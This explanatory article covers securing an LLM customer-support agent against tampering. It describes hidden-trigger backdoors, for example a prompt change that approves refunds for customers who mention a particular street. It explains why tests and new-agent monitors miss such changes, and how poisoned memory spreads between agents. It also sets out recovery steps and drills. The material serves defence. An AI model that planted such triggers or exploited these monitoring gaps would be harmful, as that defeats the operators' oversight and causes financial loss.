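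The calculation fails when the change has a hidden trigger, because each test no longer has a 1% chance of revealing it. Suppose the tampered prompt instructs the agent to approve any refund for customers who mention a particular street. Those customers might make up 1% of real sessions, but if none of the test requests mentions the street, the tests can't reveal the change, even if there are 299,000 of them.

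*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists other possible triggers, including a date, a combination of ordinary words, the name of a tool, and details that build up over several messages. Testing them all is impractical, because even a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million possible pairs.

Replaying recent customer conversations on a test copy of the agent would make the trigger more likely to be found, because real customers may mention the street even if the team never thinks to. But the intruder could choose a trigger that only the intruder will use. If the trigger is in the shop's own configuration, it is a readable line of text, so comparing the prompt with the approved copy would reveal it immediately. That comparison wouldn't reveal a trigger on somebody else's tool server or in the model's weights.

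### Why a new agent is hard to monitor

Monitoring software often learns what is normal from an agent's past activity, but a newly launched agent has none. Suppose a shop's agent normally gives refunds in 10% of conversations, and a tampered prompt raises this to 15%. In the first 40 conversations, the shop would expect four refunds without tampering and six with it, but chance alone could easily produce anything from one to seven without tampering. After 1,000 conversations, the expected numbers are 100 and 150, and chance rarely moves the first figure by more than about 20. The shop could therefore serve hundreds of customers before the difference became clear.

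A baseline recorded after the tampering is worse than none, because the monitor then treats the 15% refund rate as normal and may raise an alarm when the team repairs the agent and the rate falls.

The baseline from stage 1 of the launch helps avoid this. The team can also compare the new agent's refund rate with that of the previous release or of human staff. In the first days, the configuration comparison is the most reliable check because it needs no history. As a similar precaution, Quadri's software gives a higher risk score to agents less than seven days old.

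### Recovering in the right order

If the shop finds that somebody has tampered with its agent, it should stop the agent, preserve evidence, revoke credentials, and rebuild the agent from a verified copy. It should then inspect memory and neighbouring agents, and finally review past actions.

To stop the agent, the team closes it to new customers and cuts its network access but leaves its machine running. A platform such as AWS's deletes the machine soon after the session goes idle, along with anything the intruder left on it, so the team should copy the files, memory, settings and tool descriptions before then. If the platform doesn't allow that, the separate log may be the only evidence left.

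The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making copies before containing the incident, while *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, begins with isolation. If the agent is still issuing refunds, the shop should isolate it first, since blocking its network access takes seconds and destroys little evidence.

The team should then cancel every credential the agent could read and issue new ones only to the rebuilt agent, because a surviving hook like Miasma's could steal any new credentials given to the old one.

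The rebuilt agent should start on a new machine from the last signed manifest that predates the tampering. Cleaning the old machine is riskier because the team may not find everything the intruder changed. Matsuoka warns that restoring a backup may bring the hidden change back if the agent's own credentials can alter its backups.

Restoring only part of the agent creates another risk. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an agent that scans a repository after malicious files are removed, then records in its memory that the repository is safe. If the team later restores the files from before the cleanup but keeps the agent's memory, the agent may release the malicious files as verified. The team should therefore discard the old results and run the checks again.

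An agent's memory needs separate inspection because a bad instruction can spread after its source is gone. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) gave agents a withdrawn policy that their memory system still returned. In 62 runs, the first agent made an unsafe decision and wrote it in a journal. A second agent, asked an ordinary question, repeated the decision in 42 of those runs (67.7%) without seeing the withdrawn policy. Filtering what the second agent read cut this to 13 runs (21.0%).

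The shop can't fix a false refund rule just by deleting it from the support agent's memory if a billing agent has already copied it into a summary. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) advises tracing a bad record through every summary, copy and agent that drew on it. Tracing is much more reliable when records show where each memory came from, because the team can only repair the copies it finds.

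Finally, the team should list everything the agent did since the earliest date the tampering could have happened, not just since the first alert. The team can reverse wrong refunds and correct orders, but if customers' data has left the company, it may have to notify those customers and a regulator. The team should then repeat the agent's staged launch. *SoK* also recommends turning the incident into a permanent test. For the shop, this would be a request that triggers the wrong refund.

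### How quickly can a team recover?

Nobody seems to have published the results of an exercise in which a team had to find and repair a tampered agent. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly discussion exercises, practical drills with measured response times, and a review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident, but it doesn't say how fast a good response should be.

Research has focused on preventing attacks. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) counted 452 safeguards in the work it reviewed, but classed only 14 as corrective and two as recovery measures. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) argues that teams should specify recovery when they deploy an agent instead of improvising after an incident.

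Railway took six and a half hours to notice its intruder and about 26 hours to shut the intruder out. If the shop took as long to notice tampering, it would receive about 90 refund requests in that time, based on 10,000 a month. If the refund tool itself enforces the £20 limit, an agent that approved them all would pay out at most £1,800. But an attacker could send many more requests, so the tool should also limit total refunds per hour.

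The shop can run a drill to measure how quickly it responds to tampering. On an unannounced day, one developer raises the refund limit on a test copy of the agent. The team records how long it takes to notice the change, stop the agent, cancel its keys and get a rebuilt copy through the stage 1 tests. If nobody notices within a day, the developer should end the drill, and the team should fix its alerts before practising the later steps.
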